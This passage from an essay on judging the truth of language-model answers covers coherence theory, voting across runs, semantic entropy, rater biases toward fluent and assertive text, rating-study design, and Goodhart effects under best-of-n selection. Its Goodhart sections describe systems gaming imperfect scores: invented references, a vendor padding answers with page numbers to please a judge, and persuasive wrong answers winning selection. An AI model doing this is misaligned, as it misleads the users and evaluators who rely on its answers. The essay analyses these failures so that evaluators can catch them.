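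| Set | None false | One false | Two false | All false | All true, reliability 0.5 | All true, reliability 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

With good sources, the main worry is a single false claim, which is more likely in the first set. With poor sources, there could easily be two false claims, which is more likely in the second. A measure that ranks the first set as more coherent gives the wrong answer at 0.9, and one that ranks the second higher gives the wrong answer at 0.5.

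Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who say the same thing. The witnesses who are either both reliable or both guessing are enough to show the idea. These are the probabilities that Smith is guilty after both have named him:

| Chance that the witnesses are reliable | Two suspects | Ten suspects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

If the witnesses are probably guessing, it matters most that Smith was an unlikely culprit to begin with. If they have a fair chance of being reliable, it matters more that two guessers would seldom pick the same name out of ten. Any measure that scores the two situations differently will get one of the rows wrong.

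### How much do the results rule out?

Meijs and Douven (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, set out several ways for a coherentist to resist. One is to say that two sets are equally coherent if which one is more probable depends on how reliable the sources are. This preserves the claim that more coherent sets are more probable, but it seems a bit too convenient, and their own example makes it hard to accept. The first set in the example is "this chair is brown", "electrons are negatively charged" and "today is Thursday". The second is "this bird is black", "this bird is a crow" and "this bird has a lifelong mate". The second set is plainly more coherent, yet Meijs and Douven describe probabilities on which the first is more likely to be true at some levels of reliability.

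They also question what "other things being equal" should mean. Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed the reliability of the sources and the initial probability that all the claims are true. Meijs and Douven suggest holding fixed the initial probability of each separate claim instead. Schupbach (2007), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, likewise finds plausible conditions under which the result no longer holds. Huemer (2006), in his review of Olsson's *Against Coherence*, notes that Shogenji's measure does track truth if each claim's initial probability stays fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding enough things fixed can make coherence track truth by definition.

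I think Huemer's other objection is the most important one for evaluators. An unlikely story becomes more coherent, in a way that should impress us, when two witnesses tell it independently, but not when one witness tells it twice. The content is the same in both cases, so coherence can't distinguish them if it depends only on content, as the proofs assume. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the assumption, and it is also a reason to distrust any score computed from the text of an answer alone.

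Gregory Wheeler questions both the same assumption and independence, and suggests asking whether coherence is a sign of reliable sources instead of true claims. Olsson and Schubert's *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* makes the same suggestion. It is attractive because, in the calculation about witnesses, agreement raised the probability that they were reliable from 0.10 to 0.53. However, Stefan Schubert later proved that no measure of coherence tracks reliability in every case either.

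But coherence can be a good clue without working in every case. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations and found that, on almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) tested how well coherence separates entirely true sets of claims from sets containing a falsehood. They generated random possible worlds and random sets of two to seven claims, and scored each set on four measures. All four did better than chance. The best were a complicated measure from 2019 and a simpler one of their own, which compares how much the claims overlap with how much they would overlap if unrelated.

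In the simulations, every claim came with a true piece of evidence that made it more probable. Hartmann and Trpin imposed this condition because, as they say, fairy tales are highly coherent too. They conclude that coherence is probably our best guide when more direct evidence is unavailable, provided that something true already supports each claim. We usually don't know whether the claims in a language model's answer have that support.

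### Sentences in one answer

A language model chooses each token based on the text so far. Once C mentions a flood in 1925, a loan the following winter becomes a likely continuation, and it is equally likely whether or not the flood happened. This fails Huemer's test. The second sentence is like the witness who copies, and its fit with the first is evidence that the model writes consistent prose.

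Coherence might be slight evidence that an answer is true. If a model has learned about a famous bridge from many documents, its sentences about the engineer and the opening may draw partly on different documents, and a false date might then conflict with the rest. But the reader can't tell how much of the agreement comes from this and how much from the model continuing what it has already written. The half-copying witness raised the probability for Smith only from 0.30 to 0.34, and I expect most answers to involve much more copying than that.

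The same applies when a user asks "Are you sure?" in the same conversation. The model's reply is conditioned on its first answer, so a yes does not count as a second, independent report. Starting a new conversation removes that problem but leaves another.

### Asking the same model many times

Because a model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, it can give different answers to the same question. Self-consistency voting, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022, uses this variation. The user has the model work through a problem step by step in many separate runs, then ignores the reasoning and keeps the most common final answer.

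Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer on each run and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. Over 101 runs, the right answer will win a majority vote about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, it will win only about 2% of the time. Voting makes the model's most likely answer almost certain to win, whether it is right or wrong.

Voting can still work because mistakes often differ. If the model is right 40% of the time but spreads its errors over a dozen wrong answers, the right answer will still nearly always get the most votes. This is often the case in arithmetic, where the many possible slips lead to different numbers while sound methods lead to the same one. Voting helps much less when a tempting shortcut leads to one particular wrong number.

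Even a large majority of runs giving the same answer can be weak evidence that the answer is right. The runs are independent in the sense that the model makes its random choices afresh each time, but they all draw on the same training. From a thousand runs, we can estimate very precisely how often this model answers 1931, but we may still have no idea how often a model that favours 1931 is right.

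Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as numbers. Semantic entropy, which researchers at Oxford developed, handles answers in ordinary sentences:

1. Ask the question several times in separate runs.
2. Put answers in the same group if they mean the same thing. Usually a language model decides this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
3. Work out each group's probability p, most simply as its share of the answers.
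4. Add up −p × ln(p) over the groups.

If six answers out of ten give 1931, three give 1928 and one gives 1930, the score is about 0.90. Ten answers that all give 1931 score 0, however they are worded, and ten answers that each give a different year score about 2.30. Without the grouping, ten differently worded sentences giving 1931 would also score about 2.30, even though they agree on the date.

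A high score is a good warning that the model is making something up, because an invented date tends to vary from one run to the next. A low score is harder to interpret, because the method can't detect a mistake that the model has learned. If a popular website once printed 1929 by mistake and a hundred others copied it, the model may give 1929 every time, with an entropy of zero.

An evaluator can test how well agreement between runs predicts correctness using questions with known answers. The evaluator runs each question, say, twenty times and groups the questions by how many runs agree. If the shared answer is right for 95% of the questions on which at least eighteen runs agree, then that much agreement is strong evidence that the answer to a similar question is right. The test questions should therefore resemble those that readers will ask.

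### Asking a different model

A second model should help more, since a different company may have trained it differently. But both models were probably trained on many of the same web pages, and one may even have been trained on text the other generated.

Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and each question has nine possible wrong answers. If their errors are independent and evenly spread, they will agree on about 64 questions, and about one in 145 of those shared answers will be wrong. Now suppose they share half their errors: both are right on 70 questions, both give the same wrong answer on 10, and each is wrong alone on a different 10. They now agree on 80 questions, and one in eight of those shared answers is wrong. The models agree more often when they share errors, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

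Each model's accuracy figure doesn't show this, since each is right 80% of the time in both cases. An evaluator needs to know how often the models give the same wrong answer. If that happens much more often than chance would predict, a third similar model won't help much, but a source that none of them learned from will help much more.

### What a contradiction proves

Incoherence is more informative than coherence. If an answer gives the bridge's opening as 1926 in one paragraph and 1931 in another, we know without checking a source that at least one date is wrong, though not which. The main claim may still be true if the error is in a side detail.

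This applies only to real contradictions. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" can both be true if Tweety is a penguin, even though they look odd together. Small discrepancies between human witnesses can even be reassuring, because people who have rehearsed a story together tend to give accounts that match too closely.

Disagreement between runs also limits accuracy. If the most common answer to a question appears in 60% of the runs, and the other answers are incompatible with it, the model can't have been right in more than 60% of the runs. If the most common answer's share averages 70% over a set of questions, at most 70% of all the answers are right. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, since a model could give the same wrong answer every time.

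A contradiction is worth recording before anyone repairs it. A model asked to make its answer consistent may change 1931 in the second paragraph to match a false date of 1926 elsewhere. The new version will read better, but the reader will have lost the only visible sign that the date is wrong.

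## Collecting human ratings: what readers reward

Most wrong answers don't contradict themselves, so developers and evaluators also rely on raters. A rater without the sources has to judge by the text, where it's easy to confuse how smoothly it reads with how sure it sounds, how difficult its words are and how long it is. These qualities don't all affect readers in the same way. Long words, for example, can make an author look learned but also make a text harder to read.

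### Why easy statements seem true

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for the feeling of ease that comes with reading or recognising something. To test whether it affects belief, they vary how easy a statement is to process while keeping its content the same.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in strong blue or red, and the rest were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to see. The students judged the fainter statements true about as often as they would have by guessing, and the clearer ones significantly more often.

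*The differential effects of fluency due to repetition* (Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello, 2015) reports that the effect was very small, with d = 0.13, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. At that size, a random score from the higher group beats a random score from the lower group about 54% of the time. Other experiments on visual ease have produced values from 0.12 to 1.65, too wide a range for any one figure to be trusted.

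Repetition seems to have a larger effect. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had people rate forty statements from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). In a later session the same people rated another set of forty, including twenty repeats, and rated the repeats as more likely to be true. A 2010 meta-analysis put this "illusory truth effect" at d = 0.49, or about 64% in the comparison above. That figure may be less exact than it looks, because some of the papers don't report enough to calculate an effect size without strong assumptions. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) have since gathered 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, partly out of concern about publication bias.

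Labelling a statement as false doesn't reliably prevent the effect. In a 1992 experiment, Begg and colleagues told people that everything a male voice said was true and everything a female voice said was false, or the reverse. Later, they judged statements from the "false" voice to be true more often than statements they had never heard. A rater who has read about the same flood in a dozen answers from one model may also begin to find it familiar.

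Some related findings have not held up. Earlier work suggested that concrete wording makes statements seem truer, but a preregistered replication by Henderson and two colleagues (2019) found no effect that reached the minimum size they had set in advance as meaningful. Nearly all of this research also uses single trivia statements that people have little other basis for judging. It shows that people can mistake ease of processing for truth, but not how often they do so with a page-long answer.

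### Long words and clever authors

If readers reward text that is easy to read, they should penalize needless difficulty. Many students write as if the opposite were true. In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates reported in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006), 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent.

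He then ran five experiments on whether this works. In the first, he took personal statements written for graduate school applications and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable entry in a thesaurus. Students decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. Clumsy substitutions might have spoiled the essays, so the second experiment compared two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. In the third, he replaced words in a sociology abstract with shorter ones. In the last two, he changed only the font or the amount of toner in the printer.

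| What differed | Students | Score for easier text | Score for harder text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Words in admissions essays (−7 to 7) | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Translation, Descartes named as author (1 to 7) | 39 in all | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Translation, no author named (1 to 7) | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Words in a sociology abstract (1 to 7) | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Font (1 to 7) | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Toner (1 to 7) | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

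Readers rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The harder text got the lower rating in every comparison until the one where the page was printed with low toner, when it got the higher rating. Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers could see why the page was hard to read, tried not to hold it against the author, and overcorrected.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The effects were moderate for the abstract (d = 0.44) and the font (d = 0.48) and large for the toner (d = 1.09), but the toner study had only 27 students. For the admissions essays, Oppenheimer reports a difference significant at the 0.05 level, but the test statistic he gives, F(2, 70) = 2.46, corresponds to a probability of about 0.09. The font result is significant at the 0.05 level only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. All the students were at Stanford, and Oppenheimer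 warns that experts might find jargon easy and think less of an author who avoids it.

Oppenheimer measured how intelligent the author seemed, not whether readers believed the text, and the two can differ. He cites earlier work in which students who used more long words in their assignments tended to get better exam grades. If so, readers who mark down long words sometimes give lower ratings to the people who know most.

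### Ten kinds of error

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is the most thorough early test on language models. The study tested what influences the single quality score that developers often collect. The texts were 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, including both the human-written originals and versions by four models.

One group of online workers gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. A separate group answered yes or no to whether it contained each of ten errors:

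- harmful content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting as if it were a person, or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring instructions on format or length
- irrelevance
- factual error
- misrepresenting material in the request, which Hosking and colleagues call inconsistency
- self-contradiction

Using two groups matters because someone who has just gone through a list of errors will probably have it in mind when giving an overall score. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the second group, and those scores followed the listed errors more closely.

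They then fitted a regression to estimate how many points each error takes off the first group's score. Six of the ten errors lowered the score, refusal by the most and factual errors and inconsistency by much less. The other four had no measurable effect, but they were also the rarest. Raters may well care about harmful content, for example, but they hardly ever saw any.

This doesn't prove that raters are indifferent to facts, because the people giving the overall scores may not have noticed the factual errors. Refusals are easier to spot, as the agreement between raters also suggests. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.94 for refusal and 0.64 for factual errors.

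As a quality check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a text the same model had written for a different request. Raters scored it below the text shown alongside it more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the misplaced texts, although neither depends on the request. Raters who have decided that an answer is bad apparently then find other faults in it. They may likewise report fewer errors in an answer that makes a good first impression.

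### Confident answers

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the answers. They gave the models one of four instructions, which raters never saw: to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic; to write assertively and persuasively; to use simple words, as if to a child; or to use technical language, as if an expert. For a fifth set, they gave no instruction about tone. This produced 1,500 answers in total. The researchers dropped the three rarest kinds of error from the list, and a third group of workers rated how assertive and how complex each answer was.

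Because tone might change how many errors a model really makes, the three researchers checked 300 answers themselves for each kind of error. They admit that their own labels aren't strictly unbiased. Leaving out refusals, these are the shares of answers in which the workers and the researchers found factual errors:

| Hidden instruction | Workers | Researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
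| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The workers missed most of the errors even in answers whose tone had not been altered. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. As a result, the workers' error counts put the three kinds of answer in the reverse of the researchers' order, with assertive answers having the fewest errors instead of the most.

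The workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a worker had to read two answers, check both for seven kinds of error and look up any facts that needed checking. Paying per pair may have discouraged workers from checking facts, because the time it took lowered their hourly pay.

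The complexity result fits less well with the idea that fancy prose hides mistakes. By the researchers' count, complex answers had fewer factual errors than simple ones, and the workers' error rates hardly changed with complexity. A rater who distrusted long words might have misjudged the answers. But the 300 checked answers were spread over five tones, or about sixty for each, so 18.6% and 25.0% are only about 11 and 15 answers, and a few different answers could have closed the gap.

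The cautious answers also have a problem, because the instruction changed more than their tone. One model given that instruction was asked how to make sloe gin. It replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Raters were right to mark that down, and the lower rating shouldn't be counted as a penalty for honesty. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer facts to get wrong.

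Across all the answers, assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, and complexity one of 0.53, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The first figure is hard to interpret because workers were asked "How assertive and persuasive is the response?", and a good answer may be persuasive because it is good. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell which influences the other. They also found that one model, Cohere's Command 52B, sounded less assertive than the others at the same level of quality, so raters don't require a forceful tone.

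All these models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The comparison is still worth repeating with any new model: vary the tone, have someone careful check a sample, and see whether the raters' mistakes change with the tone. (Whether training on such ratings makes wrong answers more convincing is a further question, which Wen and colleagues later tested directly.)

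### Longer explanations and hedged ones

Raters in the Hosking experiments preferred longer answers up to the point where repetition became a problem. A longer answer can deserve a higher score because it may cover more of the question, but its length may also make the conclusion seem more certain.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a model's answer with an explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. People tended to overestimate the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

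In a 2024 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions with help from a fictional search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more of the questions right.

So a hedge can help a reader and still lower an answer's score. Suppose answer C had said that the bridge *may* have opened in 1928 and that the model had no record of the opening. A reader would be more likely to look for the minutes, as they should. But a rater asked how happy they would be to receive the answer might well prefer the version with the mayor. Hedging also helps only if it is more common in wrong answers. If a model adds "I'm not sure" to everything, a reader learns nothing about the bridge from it.

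### Can raters say why they chose?

One obvious precaution is to ask raters for their reasons, though this works only if the stated reasons influenced their choices. A rater who writes "cites the council minutes" seems to have chosen for a better reason than one who writes "nice and clear".

Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can accurately report the reasons for their choices. Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings, and people picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned its position, and they explained their choices by differences that did not exist. In 2005 Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly handed them the one they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many explained why they had chosen the face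 they had been handed, an effect called choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on raters of chatbot answers. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of answers. For ten of the pairs, they also had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For four of those ten, the page showed the answer they had rejected. The workers failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

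In one case, a worker chose between two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The worker picked the one about the planet Venus over one that said Lucifer *is* a planet. When the rejected explanation appeared on the next page, the worker praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

The 91% makes raters look worse than they probably are. Someone may notice a swap and say nothing, out of politeness or because they blame a glitch in the website. Wu used language models to sort the written reasons by which answer they described, and then checked the results by hand:

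| What the written reason matched | Number of swaps | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The worker reported the swap | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer the worker had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The swapped answer on the screen | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither, too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% |

Only 42 of the reasons clearly fit the wrong answer on the screen, while 69 fit the answer the worker had actually chosen. The workers who gave those 69 reasons evidently remembered something of what they had liked. The 71 vague reasons ("Good response. I like it") can't be used to check anything.

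There are other reasons for caution. The answers came from a dataset published in 2022, and many of the pairs must have been close calls, since the workers agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. People can easily lose track of a choice between two mediocre answers. Nobody knows whether a historian who had just rejected an answer for a false date would fail to notice if that answer were then presented as her choice. Ordinary rating work doesn't involve swapping answers, so the experiment undermines the explanations raters give afterwards but not their original choices.

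A rater can give a good reason for a choice even if that reason played no part in it. An evaluator can get around this by asking for evidence that can be checked without knowing how the rater decided, such as the page of the minutes where a date appears. If the date is there, it doesn't matter much whether the rater already liked the answer.

### When is fluency a sensible cue?

The psychologists Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth* that it is reasonable to trust what reads easily. Their defense is reliabilist, and they count a process as reliable if it does better than chance.

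Their argument is about repetition. There are many false heights for the Great Pyramid and only one true one, so a reader should come across the true one more often than any particular false one. People also mostly say what they think is true. Most statements a person has met before are therefore probably true, and familiarity makes those statements easy to process. By Bayes' rule,

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / P(fluent),

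where P(true) is the share of truths among the statements the person has met. If meeting a statement makes it equally fluent whether it is true or false, the fluency terms cancel and P(true | fluent) equals P(true). Anything above one-half clears the bar.

In one experiment, people judged about 60% of repeated statements to be true. If 90% of familiar statements are true, and people accept 60% of them regardless of which are true, they are right about 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. That is better than the 50% expected from flipping a coin, but they would be right 90% of the time if they believed every familiar statement.

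The argument depends heavily on which statements we count. A reviewer suggested counting all possible statements, and supposing that one in a thousand is true and that a third of the true ones and a thousandth of the false ones are fluent. A fluent statement would then have only about a one-in-four chance of being true. Reber and Unkelbach reply that people judge only the statements they have met. That is fair for someone recalling a fact about a pyramid, but less fair for a rater reading a bridge's history that a model has just made up, because nobody has yet had the chance to repeat it or drop it.

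A rater has to tell true answers from false ones, and so needs a more informative cue than Reber and Unkelbach require. In their simplified case, fluency doesn't help people distinguish true familiar statements from false ones. Fluency helps a rater only if true answers read more smoothly than false ones. Suppose 70% of the answers to some question are true. If people write the answers, and 80% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones read smoothly, a smooth answer is true with probability 0.82. If a language model writes them, and 98% of the true ones and 97% of the false ones read smoothly, the probability is still about 0.70. Relying on smoothness makes sense in the first case, but in the second the rater learns almost nothing from it.

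The better defence of human ratings is that raters do lower their ratings for errors they can see. In the Hosking experiments, they marked down refusals and almost always caught the misplaced answers. But raters in a hurry miss more of the visible errors. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive answers and the workers in only 1.2%, although repetition can be spotted without looking anything up.

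Habits of this kind can change with practice. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, people judged easy statements and learned after each one whether they had judged correctly. When the clearly printed statements were always false, people began to treat clear print as a sign of falsehood, and they came to treat repetition the same way. Silva and colleagues found that the new habit didn't carry over to repetition when they varied colour and repetition together. Training for raters should therefore use answers like the ones they will be judging. It should include both right and wrong answers that read smoothly, so that raters don't just learn the opposite bias of distrusting good prose.

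### Designing the rating study

Everything the rater needs to settle the question should be on the screen next to the answer. For the bridge question, the rater needs the minutes, open at the right page where possible, and a way to look up the local history that answer B cites. If no source is available, the study can't measure truth, and its results shouldn't be reported as truth ratings.

The evaluator should base the time allowed for rating on a trial rather than on the budget. They can time a few careful people checking twenty answers, then pay everyone else for at least that much time. Paying by the hour is safer than paying by the answer, which rewards raters for not checking the archive. Raters should also have three options for each factual claim: right, wrong, and "I couldn't check this". Without the third option, an error nobody looked for is recorded the same way as a fact somebody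 confirmed.

Domain experts are worth paying for when reading the source takes skill, as with old handwriting or a medical trial. They are less useful as a substitute for the source. A historian of bridges will notice if the construction method is wrong for the 1920s, but is unlikely to know when a small bridge opened.

Raters should judge truth and style in separate questions, because their overall impression of an answer affects their judgment of its facts. Preferably, one group checks the claims and another scores the writing. If the same people must do both, they should check the facts first. Asking about accuracy can also help. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, report that repeating advertising claims no longer made them seem truer when people were concentrating on accuracy.

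Taking a majority vote is a bad way to combine reports of errors. Suppose three raters each have an independent 30% chance of catching a false date. At least one will catch it about 66% of the time, but two or more will catch it only 22% of the time, so a majority vote would miss most of the errors that someone caught. It is better to send any answer with a reported error to another person, who can look at the evidence.

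None of this guarantees that raters can spot errors, so the study should measure how well they do. The evaluator takes answers known to be right, changes one fact in some of them, and mixes both kinds in with the ordinary work. The share of wrong answers that raters accept is their false positive rate. The unchanged answers reveal whether a rater got a rate of zero by rejecting everything. Some of the test answers should contain real model errors confirmed by an expert, since an altered fact may be easier or harder to catch than a model's own mistakes.

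Small samples can't measure raters' false positive rate precisely enough. If raters accept 5 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 47%. If they accept 46 of 200, the interval narrows to about 18% to 29%.

Researchers should also measure the rate separately for each style of answer, by planting the same error in a plain version and an assertive one and showing each version to different raters. The next table shows what can go wrong otherwise. Two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. Raters accept 95% of the right answers from both, but they accept 20% of the plain system's wrong answers and 40% of the assertive system's.

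| | Plain system | Assertive system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 120 |
| Total accepted | 725 | 785 |

The assertive system appears to be six percentage points better, though it is right exactly as often. If the evaluator knows the rates, the true accuracy can be recovered from the share of answers accepted:

accuracy = (share accepted − false positive rate) / (share of right answers accepted − false positive rate).

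For the plain system this is (0.725 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.70, and for the assertive one (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.70. Using one average rate of 30% for both would give 0.65 and 0.75, which would make the false difference larger than it was before the correction.

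## Estimating what selection does to an imperfect score

An evaluator who knows the raters' false positive rate can correct a system's average score, but can't use that rate alone to predict what will happen once someone uses the scores to choose answers. A developer might generate a hundred answers about the bridge and show the user only the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection (here n is 100). Or the developer might train the model until high-scoring answers become common. In both cases, the answers that reach users are unusual, and the errors in their scores are likely to be unusual too.

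### A score with two parts

The simplest model of the problem is

M = G + ξ.

The score M is the sum of G, which is how well justified the answer is, and ξ (the Greek letter xi), which is everything else that affects the score. We can call ξ style, though it includes luck as well as length, layout and the assertive tone that raters seem to reward. All three are on the same scale, with 0 for an average answer. An answer with G = 1 and ξ = 2 scores 3, so it beats a better-justified answer with G = 2 and ξ = 0.

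Nobody observes G and ξ separately. If they did, they would select on G. The model is useful for identifying which facts about style determine whether selection helps or does damage.

### Four mechanisms

In their paper on Goodhart's law, Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a score and its goal.

The mildest form is regressional Goodhart, which requires only noise in the score. Suppose several answers cite the same minutes, and one scores highest because it happens to open with a livelier sentence. Its score overstates how much better it is. Selecting for high scores therefore also selects for style that happens to raise them, which Manheim and Garrabrant say is unavoidable with any inexact measure.

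In extremal Goodhart, the score works on ordinary answers and fails on extreme ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better among those the raters saw, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and selection will then favor answers that are far too long. They had seen this happen in other experiments. What produces the answers can also change at the extremes. A system that gives three references for an answer about a small town's bridge may have found three documents, but one that gives forty is probably inventing them.

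Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes how answers are produced, instead of choosing among existing answers. People who name the council minutes have usually read them. If a developer instructs a model to name a document in every answer, more answers will name documents, but the model won't have read any more of them. We should then expect answers like Answer B, with its invented local history.

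In adversarial Goodhart, someone with a different goal exploits the score. Suppose the town will buy whichever history chatbot scores highest, and a vendor discovers that the judge gives higher scores to answers with page numbers. The vendor wants the contract and has no stake in whether the date is right, so it will make its chatbot supply plenty of page numbers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

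The mechanisms often occur together. The vendor's trick, for example, is also a case of causal Goodhart. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that the mechanisms tend to appear as optimisation gets stronger, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. A score that has held up under weak optimisation may therefore fail under stronger optimisation.

### The best of a hundred answers

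Take the regressional case first. Suppose G and ξ are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. The variances add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.
2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The winning score therefore averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55.
3. G and ξ have the same distribution and contribute to M in the same way. Given the score, each is expected to account for half of it.
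4. The winner therefore has an average G of about 1.77, and 1.77 of style.

Selection has helped a lot, since answers picked at random have an average G of 0. Selecting with a perfect score would have given an average G of 2.51, so this score achieves about 71% of the possible benefit even though half of what it measures is style.

In this case, someone who takes 3.55 as a measure of justification overestimates it by a factor of two. Halving every score corrects the estimate without changing which answer scores highest. If G and ξ have different variances, the right multiplier is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

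The average G also keeps rising with more selection, to 2.29 with 1,000 answers and 2.60 with 5,000. Gao and colleagues prove that if G and the noise are independent and both normal, expected quality always rises with the score. So when quality falls as the score rises, the cause must be something other than mild noise.

### One bad answer in a thousand

Now suppose each answer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being persuasive but bad, with G = −1 and ξ = 10, for a score of 9. Answer C might be like this if it also had footnotes and a quotation from the mayor. An ordinary answer reaches 9 only about once in ten billion tries, so a bad answer almost always wins if the pool contains one.

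The chance that a pool of n answers contains at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For n = 100 this is about 0.095, and the winner's expected G is

0.905 × 1.77 + 0.095 × (−1) ≈ 1.51.

The same steps give the other rows:

| Answers generated | Chance that a bad one wins | Average G if there is no bad one | Average G of the winner | Average score of the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.09 | 1.07 | 2.24 |
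| 100 | 9.5% | 1.77 | 1.51 | 4.07 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 2.29 | 0.21 | 7.38 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 2.60 | −0.98 | 8.97 |

Quality peaks at about 90 answers and then collapses, while the score keeps rising. A developer who looks only at the last column will think the answers are still improving.

The usual way of validating a score wouldn't reveal the problem. Across all answers, the correlation between M and G is 0.69, compared with 0.71 in the first case. If an evaluator checks 200 answers at random, there is an 82% chance that none of them are bad.

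One remedy is quantilization, which Demski and Garrabrant describe as choosing at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best. With 1,000 answers, picking one at random from the ten highest scorers gives an average G of about 1.6, compared with 0.21 for taking the top scorer. On average only one of the ten is bad, so it usually isn't picked. In general, if answers are overrated by an average of c points, answers drawn at random from the top fraction f are overrated by an average of at most c/f points. Here the bad answers contribute 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 points of overrating, so drawing from the top 1% limits their contribution to one point.

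The method still depends on choosing f well. With f at 0.1%, nearly every answer picked would be bad. Demski and Garrabrant caution that lowering f can seem to improve results until they fail, possibly without warning.

### Weak and strong Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the same equation in general. They keep only the top fraction α of options by score and ask how M and G are correlated among those options as α shrinks. They call it weak Goodhart if the correlation goes to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong Goodhart if it becomes negative, in which case further selection can be harmful.

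Which one occurs depends largely on the tail of ξ, meaning how quickly large values become rare. In a normal distribution they become rare extremely fast. In a power-law distribution they do so much more slowly, with each doubling in size making a value rarer by the same factor. These are the main results when G and ξ are independent:

| Distribution of G | Distribution of ξ | What happens as selection gets stronger |
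| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | Normal | Expected G keeps rising; the correlation falls very slowly towards zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Expected G rises to a plateau; the correlation reaches zero |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Expected G rises, then falls back to the average without selection; the correlation turns negative |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The correlation approaches 1 |

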